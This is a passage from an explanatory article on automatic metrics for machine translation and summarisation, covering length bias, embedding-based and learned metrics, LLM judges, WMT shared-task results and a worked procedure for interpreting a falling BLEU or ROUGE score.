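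To remove the effect, Guo and Vosoughi fitted a Bayesian network, a model of how several variables depend on one another, to predict a score from the system and the lengths of the source, reference and summary. For each summary they made two predictions. One, ŝ<sub>g</sub>, uses the summary's actual length, and the other, ŝ<sub>r</sub>, supposes that it is as long as its reference. The adjusted score is

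s<sub>adj</sub> = s − α × s × (ŝ<sub>g</sub> − ŝ<sub>r</sub>) / ŝ<sub>g</sub>

where s is the original score and α sets how much of the difference to remove. Suppose a summary scores 0.40, and the network predicts 0.36 at its actual length and 0.32 at the reference length. Full correction (α = 1) lowers the score to 0.36, while α = 1/4 lowers it only to 0.39.

The test used human ratings of coherence for 14 systems from the SummEval collection. The correction worked best at α = 1/4, where Kendall's τ between metric scores and human ratings rose by 0.1 on average. This means the metrics ranked four or five more of the 91 pairs of systems in the same order as the human ratings. At that setting, only one of the 14 metrics got worse, compared with five under the older method of dividing by a random system's score. The researchers found the best α on the same ratings they used to report the gain,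 so the improvement would probably be smaller on new data.

The main objection to ŝ<sub>r</sub> is that it estimates what a summary would have scored at the reference's length, which makes that length the standard for every text. A reference may be short only because a website's editors had room for three bullet points. Guo and Vosoughi acknowledge that longer summaries may suit law and medicine, where completeness matters more. Their test couldn't detect a loss of completeness, because a summary can be coherent and still leave out something important.

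The correction can also err in favour of long texts. Where scores fall with length, ŝ<sub>g</sub> is lower than ŝ<sub>r</sub>, so the formula raises the score by the same proportion whether the text grew through useful detail or padding. At most, a correction removes the average effect of length, but it does not measure whether the extra words in a particular text are useful.

### Metrics that compare meaning

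BERTScore replaces exact matches with degrees of similarity. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that reflects its meaning in context. The metric pairs every word in one text with the most similar word in the other:

precision = average, over the output's words, of each word's highest similarity to a reference word

recall = average, over the reference's words, of each word's highest similarity to an output word

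F1 still combines precision and recall. "Soccer" now gets most of the credit that an exact match for "football" would get, so harmless synonyms lower the score much less than under BLEU. Added length can still lower precision, though less severely, because precision is still an average over the output's words. An added word lowers it whenever the word's similarity to its closest match in the reference is below the current average.

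COMET and MetricX are learned metrics, neural networks trained to predict human ratings of translations. COMET scores a translation using the source text and a reference, and MetricX is similar. Both also have versions that don't use a reference, an approach translation researchers call quality estimation. These versions can't lower a translation's score for differing from a reference.

Replacing the metric can help about as much as replacing the reference. In Freitag and colleagues' experiment, BERTScore with the original reference reached a τ of 0.78, about the same as BLEU with the paraphrase (0.79). BERTScore with the paraphrase reached 0.82.

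These metrics have weaknesses of their own. Oliva and colleagues note that embeddings can make a sentence and its negation look alike. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) searched for such faults by adding one kind of error at a time to human-written texts and checking whether the score fell as the errors increased.

When He and colleagues cut more and more off the end of news summaries, the F1 version of BERTScore didn't fall steadily, and neither did ROUGE-2 or ROUGE-L. Recall dropped, as it should, but precision rose and cancelled the loss. Summaries of the same article probably resemble each other most at the beginning, so the remaining text matched the reference better than the text that was cut. The researchers recommend reporting precision and recall alongside F1, or giving recall more weight.

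Another metric, UniEval, scores a summary using a language model's answers to yes-or-no questions about it. The researchers replaced the summary with a sentence saying that the answer was yes and the summary was coherent, consistent and relevant. UniEval gave this sentence 0.905, higher than the 0.864 it gave human summaries. ROUGE-L gave the sentence 0.126 and human summaries 0.286. BLEU passed all the translation tests, although it usually agrees with human ratings less well than the newer metrics do. Because a metric can rank ordinary outputs well and still fail on an unusual one, He and colleagues suggest using several together.

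### Length effects without word counting

In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether metrics that need no reference still respond to length. They built passages of one to five consecutive segments, each a sentence or two long, using professionally corrected translations from English into ten languages. Every added segment was as good as the rest, so a fair quality score should have stayed the same as the passages grew longer.

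The five-segment passages scored lower on all six metrics in every language. On a scale of 0 to 100, scores dropped by 4.0 to 8.0 points on MetricX-24, 1.5 to 5.6 on CometKiwi (the reference-free version of COMET), and 5.4 to 13.5 with an LLM judge based on Qwen3-8B. One minor error lowers a score by 4 points on this scale, so MetricX-24 in effect penalized correct text as if it had one or two minor errors. A few real errors may have remained in the translations, but the researchers consider the larger drops far too big to be explained that way.

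For MetricX, they traced the cause to the training data, which contained few long translations without errors. Human annotation schemes typically add up the penalties for each error, so long passages tend to have worse totals, and the model had learned to treat length as a sign of errors. Normalising for length during training largely removed this bias. Giving the metric a reference only reduced it.

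Adding correct content is different from saying the same thing in more words. To test the second case, Zhang and colleagues had a language model rephrase translations and kept 1,759 pairs in which two professional annotators both judged the shorter and longer versions equal in quality. An unbiased metric would score the shorter version higher in 50% of the pairs.

| Metric | Shorter version preferred, from English | Shorter version preferred, into English |
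|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 | 56.4% | 51.9% |
| CometKiwi | 50.4% | 60.4% |
| LLM judge, Qwen3-8B | 49.9% | 48.9% |
| LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.6% | 42.2% |

The learned metrics tended to favour shorter texts and Gemini longer ones, while Qwen was nearly neutral. Most of these effects are small compared with how much BLEU's formula can change a text's score when the text doubles in length. They also differ in direction, so changing the metric can reverse the effect of length instead of removing it.

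### The WMT competitions since 2022

WMT also runs an annual contest that compares metrics' scores with human ratings. In the title of the 2022 results, the organisers advised "Stop using BLEU" and said that neural metrics were better and more robust. *Dynamic Meta-Metrics* (2026) lists these results along with those of later rounds.

The 2025 results complicate that advice. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) covers 16 language pairs, 14 of them with references. It measures how well each metric matched human judgments of which of two translation systems was better and, separately, which translation of a given passage was better. A control metric that does not use the translation scored 0.51 on the system comparison, so guessing would score roughly the same.

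| Metric | Agreement on systems | Agreement on passages | Agreement on systems, without metric-optimised entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.543 | 0.769 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 | 0.786 |
| BERTScore | 0.770 | 0.553 | 0.764 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.770 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.530 | 0.756 |
| TASER-Ref | 0.846 | 0.549 | 0.840 |

BLEU and chrF, which matches runs of characters instead of words, beat COMET and MetricX. Metrics that use large language models did best on systems. These included TASER-Ref, which uses OpenAI's o3, and GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt, which scored 0.849 on systems but only 0.489 on single passages.

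The last column offers a partial explanation. Some developers in the contest had optimised their translation systems for automatic metrics. Without those entries, COMET rose by 6 points and drew level with BLEU, which hardly moved. The developers had presumably been raising their scores on learned metrics, which then overstated the quality of their systems. This is Goodhart's law in the strict sense, and BLEU was largely unaffected because fewer people were optimising for it.

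Even so, COMET only caught up with BLEU, without regaining the lead that neural metrics had in 2022. Lavie and colleagues call the result surprising and say it needs more analysis. There were fewer source texts than before, they were longer and deliberately harder, and the range of languages was wider. A different way of calculating agreement on systems gave almost the same figures, so the method of comparison doesn't seem to explain the result. Other tests in the contest showed that current metrics could still be misled by fluent but irrelevant text and agreed poorly with people on languages with little training data.

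The 2026 findings, cited in *Hy-MT3* (2026), are subtitled "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators". In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about language models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. These models' rankings of translation systems agreed with human rankings better than those of traditional neural metrics did.

### LLM judges and long inputs

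An LLM judge can recognise a valid rewording and explain what is wrong with a bad one, but it may overlook errors in long texts. Domhan and Zhu (2025), in *Same evaluation, more tokens*, asked language models to mark the errors in the same translations one segment at a time (about 100 tokens), one document at a time (about 500) and five documents at a time (about 2,700).

The judges found far fewer errors when given a whole document than when given the same document one segment at a time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's error reports averaged about 300 tokens per document, while its reports on the separate segments added up to about 1,000. Domhan and Zhu suspect that chat models have learned to give answers of a typical length. In a sample of ordinary chats, 99% of responses were shorter than 516 tokens, too short to list every error in a long document.

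Missing errors would matter less if judges missed them equally for every system, but rankings often suffered too. The researchers' remedy was to show the judge the whole document and ask about one sentence at a time. The table gives the share of system pairs that two models ranked correctly:

| Judge and method | One document | Five documents |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, whole text at once | 72.1% | 72.6% |
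| Qwen2.5-32B, sentence by sentence | 80.6% | 82.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, whole text at once | 82.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3, sentence by sentence | 85.0% | 86.6% |

The sentence method took from two to more than four times as long to run, and it can't detect a sentence that the translator left out. Training GPT-4o on human error annotations of different lengths also made its error counts more consistent. The models in this study date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may handle long inputs better.

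These results and those of Zhang and colleagues, whose judges became harsher as passages grew, can both be true. A judge might mark two errors in each of five segments when it reads them separately, but only five errors when it reads them as one passage. The passage then scores lower than a single segment because it has more marked errors, even though the judge has missed half of the ten it would otherwise have found. LLM judges' preference for long answers, covered earlier, is a separate effect that applies when a judge chooses between two texts.

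### Scoring a set of outputs

All these methods usually score each output alone, so a system gets no credit for producing several good answers. MAUVE can reward that variety because it compares a whole collection of machine-written texts with a collection of human ones. It turns each text into an embedding, groups similar embeddings into clusters and compares how the two collections are distributed across the clusters. A system that repeats one safe answer leaves most clusters empty and scores badly, however good the answer is. In the example with three wordings, the system that copies human proportions would score best.

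MAUVE depends heavily on the model that supplies the embeddings. Tianxing He and colleagues replaced ten consecutive tokens in each of 1,000 human texts with random ones. With GPT-2, MAUVE's default at the time, errors at the start of the texts lowered the score only from 0.961 to 0.949, while the same errors at the end lowered it to 0.005. MAUVE uses the embedding of the last token, and GPT-2's attention is mainly on nearby words. With RoBERTa, the score dropped sharply wherever the errors were, but it did not drop when sentences were in the wrong order. With ELECTRA, it dropped in both tests.

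Best-of-k scoring is simpler. The system writes k outputs, and the evaluator keeps the highest score for each reference. With outputs y<sub>1</sub> to y<sub>k</sub>, references r<sub>1</sub> to r<sub>M</sub> and any metric s,

coverage = (1 / M) × Σ<sub>j</sub> max<sub>i</sub> s(y<sub>i</sub>, r<sub>j</sub>)

A varied system does well because different outputs can match different references. So can a careless one, if it guesses often enough. Take three references, one for each valid wording, and a system that picks at random from 20 wordings, 17 of them wrong. The table compares it with the two systems from the earlier example, counting an exact match as 1 and anything else as 0:

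| System | Coverage, 10 outputs | Coverage, 50 outputs | Share of outputs that are valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest wording | 0.33 | 0.33 | 100% |
| Wordings in human proportions | 0.95 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Random choice from 20 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 15% |

With ten outputs, the guesser already scores higher than a system that never makes a mistake. With 50, it scores almost as high as the good varied system, even though 85% of what it writes is wrong. Those errors show up in the last column, which an evaluator can calculate by reversing the comparison, taking each output's best score against any reference and averaging over the outputs. This reverse score has a weakness too, because it counts a valid answer as a bad guess if the answer appears in none of the references. Using a small k also limits the guesser, and it is closer to how people use a system when they read only one or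 two answers.

### What researchers use now

Researchers have mostly used these alternatives alongside BLEU and ROUGE instead of replacing them. In the survey by Yang and colleagues, 87.4% of translation-only papers from 2020 to 2025 used BLEU. COMET has been the second most common translation metric since 2022. ROUGE and BERTScore dominate in summarisation. BLEU is still the most frequent automatic metric in dialogue research, even though a good reply may share no words with the reference.

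Yang and colleagues attribute this partly to single-reference datasets and to the speed of overlap metrics, which also return the same score every time. They recommend using BLEU and ROUGE only as secondary measures for open-ended text. The 2025 WMT results support keeping them in that role, at least in translation, as a check on metrics that developers optimise for.

Human ratings could settle many of the disagreements between metrics, but they are becoming less common. Only 26% of translation papers included any, and across all tasks the share fell from 51% to 43% over the period. Of the 679 papers that used an LLM judge, 254 compared it with human judgements. In a sample of these comparisons, the LLM judges agreed moderately well with people on overall quality, but the median correlation for fluency and for coherence was around 0.4 or lower.

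## How should an evaluator interpret a falling score?

A score can fall because of the scoring software, the length of the outputs, their wording or their content. Calculations can separate most of these causes, but someone has to read the texts to find out whether they got worse. The easiest checks should come first, because each one rules out a cause that would confuse the next check.

### Check that the scoring hasn't changed

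Two BLEU scores are comparable only if they were calculated in the same way. *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) scored the same German–English translations with several common settings. Most of these settings concerned tokenisation, which splits a text into words and punctuation marks.

| Processing of output and reference | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Widely used external tokeniser | 31.2 |
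| The same, with compounds such as "rich-text" split in two | 31.7 |
| The metric's own tokeniser | 33.0 |
| The metric's own tokeniser, ignoring capital letters | 34.2 |

The highest and lowest scores for the same translations differ by three points. The number of references affects the score at least as much. An English–Finnish system scored 22.04 with one reference and 25.25 with two.

ROUGE scores can also depend on the software used to compute them. *CiteBench*, a 2022 test of systems that write citations for scientific papers, reports that switching to another ROUGE package raised ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L by about 3 points. It attributes the difference to stemming, which only one of the packages did by default. Stemming reduces words to their stems, so that "falls" matches "falling".

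An evaluator should rescore the old and new outputs together, with the same software, settings and references. Copying the old score from a paper is risky. When *On the State of German (Abstractive) Text Summarization* (2023) tried to reproduce published ROUGE scores, only one result came within 0.5 points of the original.

An evaluator should also check whether the fall is larger than chance variation. One way is the bootstrap, which redraws the test items at random many times, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference between the systems' scores each time. If the new system scores lower in nearly every redraw, the fall probably doesn't depend on a few unusual items.

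### Report length, precision and recall separately

The rest of the procedure uses an invented example in which every reference has 50 words. System A writes 50 words per answer, and on average 25 of them match the reference. Its successor, system B, writes 90 words per answer, of which 32 match.

| System | Words | Matches | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
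| B | 90 | 32 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.46 |

F1 alone suggests that B is somewhat worse. Precision and recall, viewed separately, show that B covers more of the reference but uses many more words to do so. If both had fallen with no change in length, the likely causes would have been different wording or different content.

An evaluator using BLEU should report the output length, the brevity penalty and the four n-gram precisions. If single-word precision holds steady while four-word precision drops, the system is probably using many of the same words in a different order or with new words between them. That could be harmless rephrasing or garbled text.

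The evaluator can next calculate the match rate of the added words. B has 40 more words than A and 7 more matches, a rate of 0.175. Keeping F1 at 0.50 would have required a rate of half that score, or 0.25, which is 10 matches, three more than B gained.

This calculation treats B's answer as A's answer with 40 words added. But B may have rewritten the whole answer, so the evaluator also needs to check where the matches occur in B's text.

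### Rescore at matched length

The simplest way to do this is to cut B's answers to 50 words and score them again. If the first 50 words contain 24 matches, one fewer than A's, F1 is 0.48.

F1 falls by 0.043 in total, from 0.50 to 0.457. It falls by 0.020 when only B's first 50 words are scored, which makes the lengths equal, and by another 0.023 when B's last 40 words are included. Length therefore explains slightly more than half of the fall in F1. It also explains about 86% of the fall in precision, which drops from 0.50 to 0.48 for the first 50 words and to 0.36 for the full text.

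Truncation penalizes texts that put their key points late. If B's first 50 words were background, they might contain 15 matches and score 0.30. The last 40 words would then contain 17 matches, a rate of 0.43. A match rate that rises towards the end suggests that truncation has removed the most important part.

In that case, the evaluator can prompt both systems for answers of about 50 words. B then selects what to keep, but this is a different task from the one that produced the 90-word answers. A system that summarises its own points poorly could do badly on the short task and well on the long one.

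A third method estimates the effect of length statistically. Krishnappa and colleagues used it in *RECOM*, their study of five language models answering questions from Reddit. They fitted one line relating score to word count across all the models' answers, then compared how far each model's scores lay above or below that line. They used a single line because fitting one for each model would have removed every difference between the models' averages.

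The adjustment changed the conclusions about BERTScore. Before it, BERTScore precision appeared to separate the models better than any other metric. The largest gap between two models was 0.63 standard deviations, and the models ranked almost exactly from shortest average answer to longest. After the adjustment, the largest gap was 0.09 standard deviations. But a statistical correction can also remove real differences if the longer answers are longer because they contain more information.

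The output of a simple baseline also needs to be a suitable length. *On the State of German (Abstractive) Text Summarization* reports that, on one German dataset, taking an article's first three sentences scored 12 to 13 ROUGE-1 points lower than a baseline that could take a different number of opening sentences. A new system could easily look impressive compared with the weaker baseline.

### Compare the systems at equal diversity

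B's first 50 words still have one fewer match than A's. B may vary its wording more, for instance because it runs at a higher temperature.

To test this, the evaluator generates several answers to each question at a range of temperatures and measures how much they overlap, for example with Pairwise-BLEU. Diversity measures depend on length, so this comparison should also use 50-word texts. Suppose A's answers have a Pairwise-BLEU of 60 and B's have 40, so B's are more varied. Lowering B's temperature raises its Pairwise-BLEU to 60, and its first 50 words now contain 25 matches. The two systems then have the same F1 at equal length and diversity.

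The remaining 0.020 was therefore associated with B's greater variety. Some of that loss may still reflect mistakes, because a lower temperature removes mistakes as well as unusual wording. The evaluator should keep answers from both temperature settings so that people can check whether mistakes or unusual wording disappeared. If the score had stayed at 0.48, variety would have been a poor explanation and a difference in content a more likely one.

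### Pair the outputs with the wrong references

Some words match almost any reference. The evaluator can find out how many by scoring each output against the reference for a different question. The outputs keep their length and style, but their content no longer corresponds to the reference, so the resulting score is a floor for the metric.

Suppose A's answers match 10 words of an unrelated reference and B's match 15. About 5 of the 7 extra matches that B gained over A could then have come from text on any subject, which leaves only about 2 that depend on the question. The subtraction is rough, because clipping prevents a word in the reference from being matched twice, but it suggests that B's 40 extra words contain little of the reference's content.

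Krishnappa and colleagues published such floors for their five models by scoring each question's human replies against the model's answer to another question.

| Metric | Five models, correct pairs | Average with wrong pairs | Floor as a share of the average real score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 21.1–22.6 | 16.6 | 76% |
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 22.2–25.1 | 15.2 | 65% |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 16.7–21.8 | 12.3 | 65% |
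| BLEU-4 | 2.3–3.8 | 1.5 | 51% |
| ROUGE-2 F1 | 5.4–7.2 | 1.5 | 24% |

When answers were paired with the wrong questions, the individual models' BLEU-1 scores ranged from 15.6 to 17.6. An answer to a different question could therefore get about three quarters of a typical BLEU-1 score on this task. Taking the best match among many reference replies probably raises this floor, since an unrelated answer has more chances to share common words. A floor is comparable only to scores computed with the same metric, settings and number of references.

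Every model scored above its floor on every BLEU and ROUGE variant, so the metrics detected whether an answer belonged to its question. They were much less useful for choosing between models. On BLEU-1, the gap between any two models was less than 0.14 standard deviations, which is usually considered negligible. The largest gap on ROUGE-L was 0.40 standard deviations, but those two models' answers also differed in length, averaging 15 and 32 words.

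A metric that separates correct pairs from wrong pairs more clearly won't necessarily rank models better. One embedding-based similarity measure gave correct pairs about 29% and wrong pairs about 5%, a much clearer separation than BLEU-1's. But its scores for the five models were all within 0.6 points of each other. Three LLM judges also distinguished the models only weakly, so the models may have been close in quality. Krishnappa and colleagues had no human ratings to settle this, and they tested only fairly small models on popular English-language threads.

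Floors can also come from deliberately bad answers. Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, used ELI5, a set of Reddit questions that ask for simple explanations. They compared published systems with two methods that don't answer the question at all:

| Answer | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Answer to a random training question | 16.2 |
| The question itself, copied five times | 20.0 |
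| RAG, a published system | 16.1 |
| BART + DPR, a published system | 18.5 |
| Krishna and colleagues' system | 24.4 |
| Longest human answer | 21.2 |

Copying the question scored higher on ROUGE-L than both published systems and came within 1.2 points of a human answer. On this task, a fall of one or two points in ROUGE-L is therefore very weak evidence about quality. Volunteers who compared the new system's answers with the longest human ones preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14%, although the system had the higher ROUGE-L score.

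### Ask people about usefulness and errors

The calculations show that B scores lower because it is longer and more varied, but they don't show whether it is worse. The 40 extra words could be padding or useful detail that the reference leaves out.

Length can influence which answer people prefer, so asking for their preference isn't enough. Liu and colleagues had annotators rate summaries from 12 systems, once after reading the article and once without seeing it. The two sets of average ratings had a correlation of 0.93 with each other, and correlations of 0.88 and 0.83 with average summary length. Even annotators who had read the article may therefore have relied heavily on a general preference for longer summaries.

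Asking directly about padding may not help either. Sun and colleagues included questions about verbosity and unnecessary content, partly to give short summaries a chance to score well. Systems that wrote longer summaries tended to get better ratings on those questions too. The comparison covered only six systems and neither correlation was statistically significant, but nothing in the results suggests that the questions helped short summaries.

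It is safer to ask people narrower questions, such as whether each sentence in B's answer is useful, repetitive or wrong, and whether A or B leaves out anything important. They can also compare A with the 50-word version of B, which removes most of the influence of length. If they like the two short versions equally and mark most of B's extra sentences as useful, the lower score is largely a fault of the metric. If they mark most of those sentences as repetitive or wrong, the lower score is deserved.

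Specific questions also make annotators more consistent. In Liu and colleagues' study, agreement on general ratings of the summaries ranged from 0.22 to 0.35 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), depending on whether annotators compared them with the article, the reference or neither. When annotators only had to decide whether a summary contained a particular fact, agreement rose to 0.75.

An evaluator who counts facts still has to decide whether extra length makes a summary worse for the reader before penalising it. GSum's long summaries contained eight percentage points more of the reference facts than GLOBAL's shorter ones, but that lead shrank to less than one point (34.9 against 34.1) when Liu and colleagues penalised summaries for exceeding the reference length.

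The number of texts also matters, and many human evaluations use 50 to 100. Liu and colleagues estimated that an evaluation of 100 summaries has only about a 20% chance of detecting a real difference between systems whose ROUGE-1 recall differs by 1 to 2 points, and that 500 summaries raise the chance to about 50%. A small study that finds no difference between A and B is therefore weak evidence that they are equally good.

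Annotators also need to know the subject. Most annotators in Krishna and colleagues' study were computer science graduate students, who often couldn't tell whether an answer on an unfamiliar topic was correct. The annotators took about two minutes per pair of answers and found long answers tiring to judge, especially when only part of an answer was right.

Where possible, evaluators should test whether the text helps someone do a job. Reiter (2022), in *Why is ROUGE so popular*, says he knows of no solid evidence that ROUGE predicts real-world usefulness. He describes work on computer-written summaries of medical consultations, which doctors correct before releasing them. There, an evaluator could record how long the corrections take and how serious the errors are. This would credit B for extra detail that saves the doctor time and penalise it for padding that the doctor has to delete.

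### Give a fall more weight when few wordings are right

A drop in BLEU is more worrying for a translation of a standard safety warning than for a short story. When a text can be written well in only a few ways, an output that stops matching the references has probably lost or changed something. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends BLEU only for tasks where good outputs vary little and several different references are available.

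To interpret a falling score, an evaluator needs to know how many wordings are acceptable. The number of correct answers can be misleading, because a mathematics problem may have one correct answer and many valid explanations. BLEU agreed poorly with reward models on mathematics in the chat comparisons by Chang and colleagues.

An evaluator can estimate how much overlap to expect by scoring human texts against one another. If people who answer the same question match each other closely, there is probably a standard wording, and departures from it need a good reason. On ELI5, the two most similar human answers to a question had an average ROUGE-L of 26.2. An irrelevant answer picked at random from the training set scored 16.2 against the references, only ten points lower. Reddit users can read earlier answers and may avoid repeating them, so independent writers might have matched each other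 more often.

Even on an open-ended task, a large and sudden fall needs an explanation. For example, a system that has started answering in the wrong language will lose most of its matches with the reference text, and an overlap metric will show this quickly and with little computation.

### When developers optimise for the score

The procedure so far assumes that nobody has trained or selected B to raise its score. If developers are optimising for a metric, they also need to watch for increases that don't reflect better text.

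Evaluators should decide which trade-offs are acceptable before they see the results. A has higher precision and F1, while B has higher recall, so a team that decides afterwards could find a reason to choose either. For example, they might decide to allow answers of up to 70 words, as long as people find more useful facts and no additional errors in them.

An evaluator should keep at least one measure out of both training and selection. Chang and colleagues found that averaging BLEU with a reward model's score agreed with users more often than either did alone. This supports combining measures, but once both are part of the reward, neither is an independent check. Human raters aren't independent either if the same group supplied the preferences used in training.

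The test questions must also be new to the system. Krishna and colleagues found that at least 81% of a sample of ELI5 validation questions had a paraphrase in the training set. Copying the longest answer from the seven most similar training questions scored 21.1 on ROUGE-L, more than RAG or BART + DPR.

During training, developers should track length and diversity alongside the reward. Suppose they train B to raise its F1 and compare each saved version with the original B in 400 human judgements. These figures are again invented:

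| Version | F1 (the reward) | Average words | Pairwise-BLEU (higher is less varied) | Judges preferring it to the original B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original B | 0.46 | 90 | 40 | – |
| 1 | 0.49 | 78 | 44 | 57% |
| 2 | 0.52 | 66 | 50 | 61% |
| 3 | 0.54 | 55 | 61 | 60% |
| 4 | 0.56 | 50 | 74 | 52% |

At first the answers get shorter and people like them better, probably because training removes padding. After version 2 the reward keeps rising but the human judgements don't. Each percentage is uncertain by about five points, so versions 2 and 3 are effectively tied. By version 4, the answers to a given question have become much more alike and most of the earlier gain is gone. The developers should stop at version 2, which also meets the 70-word limit.

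The developers chose version 2 because judges liked it, so part of its 61% may be luck. They need a final comparison with new questions, and preferably new judges, before they report how much B has improved.

Human judgements are too expensive to collect at every training step, but overlap scores are quick to calculate. Chang and colleagues report that scoring outputs with BLEU can be up to 48 times as fast as using their smaller reward model. When the reward is a measure other than BLEU, developers can therefore calculate BLEU throughout training and collect human judgements when it changes abruptly.

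### What to publish with the score

Many papers omit the details readers need for these checks. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (2024) surveyed 110 papers from two 2023 conferences. About 64% of the papers that used BLEU and 63% of those that used ROUGE gave no implementation details. The survey cites Max Grusky's *Rogue Scores* (2023) on the compatibility problems this causes. In 77% of cases, authors gave no reason for choosing a metric.

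For BLEU, Post recommends letting the metric tokenise the reference itself, so that users can't alter it by accident. He wrote a program, SacreBLEU, that does this and prints a short line of text recording the settings:

- the test set and language pair
- the number of references
- the treatment of capital letters
- the tokeniser
- the smoothing method, which handles n-gram lengths with no matches
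- the software version

A reported score also needs the exact version of the test set. Researchers use two versions of the 2014 English–German WMT set, one with 2,737 sentences and one with 3,004, and many don't say which they used. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021), a review of 769 translation papers, found that authors often used SacreBLEU but left out the line recording its settings. Without that line, readers can't tell whether two scores are comparable.

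For ROUGE, authors should name the package and its version, say whether it used stemming or removed common words, and state whether the score is recall, precision or F1. *On the State of German (Abstractive) Text Summarization*, for example, reports using version 0.1.2 of the rouge-score package, a German stemmer and 2,000 bootstrap samples.

The 2024 survey also recommends publishing the systems' complete outputs and discussing where the metrics and human ratings disagree. With the outputs of A and B, a reader could count the words, cut the answers to 50 words and calculate a floor without rerunning either system.
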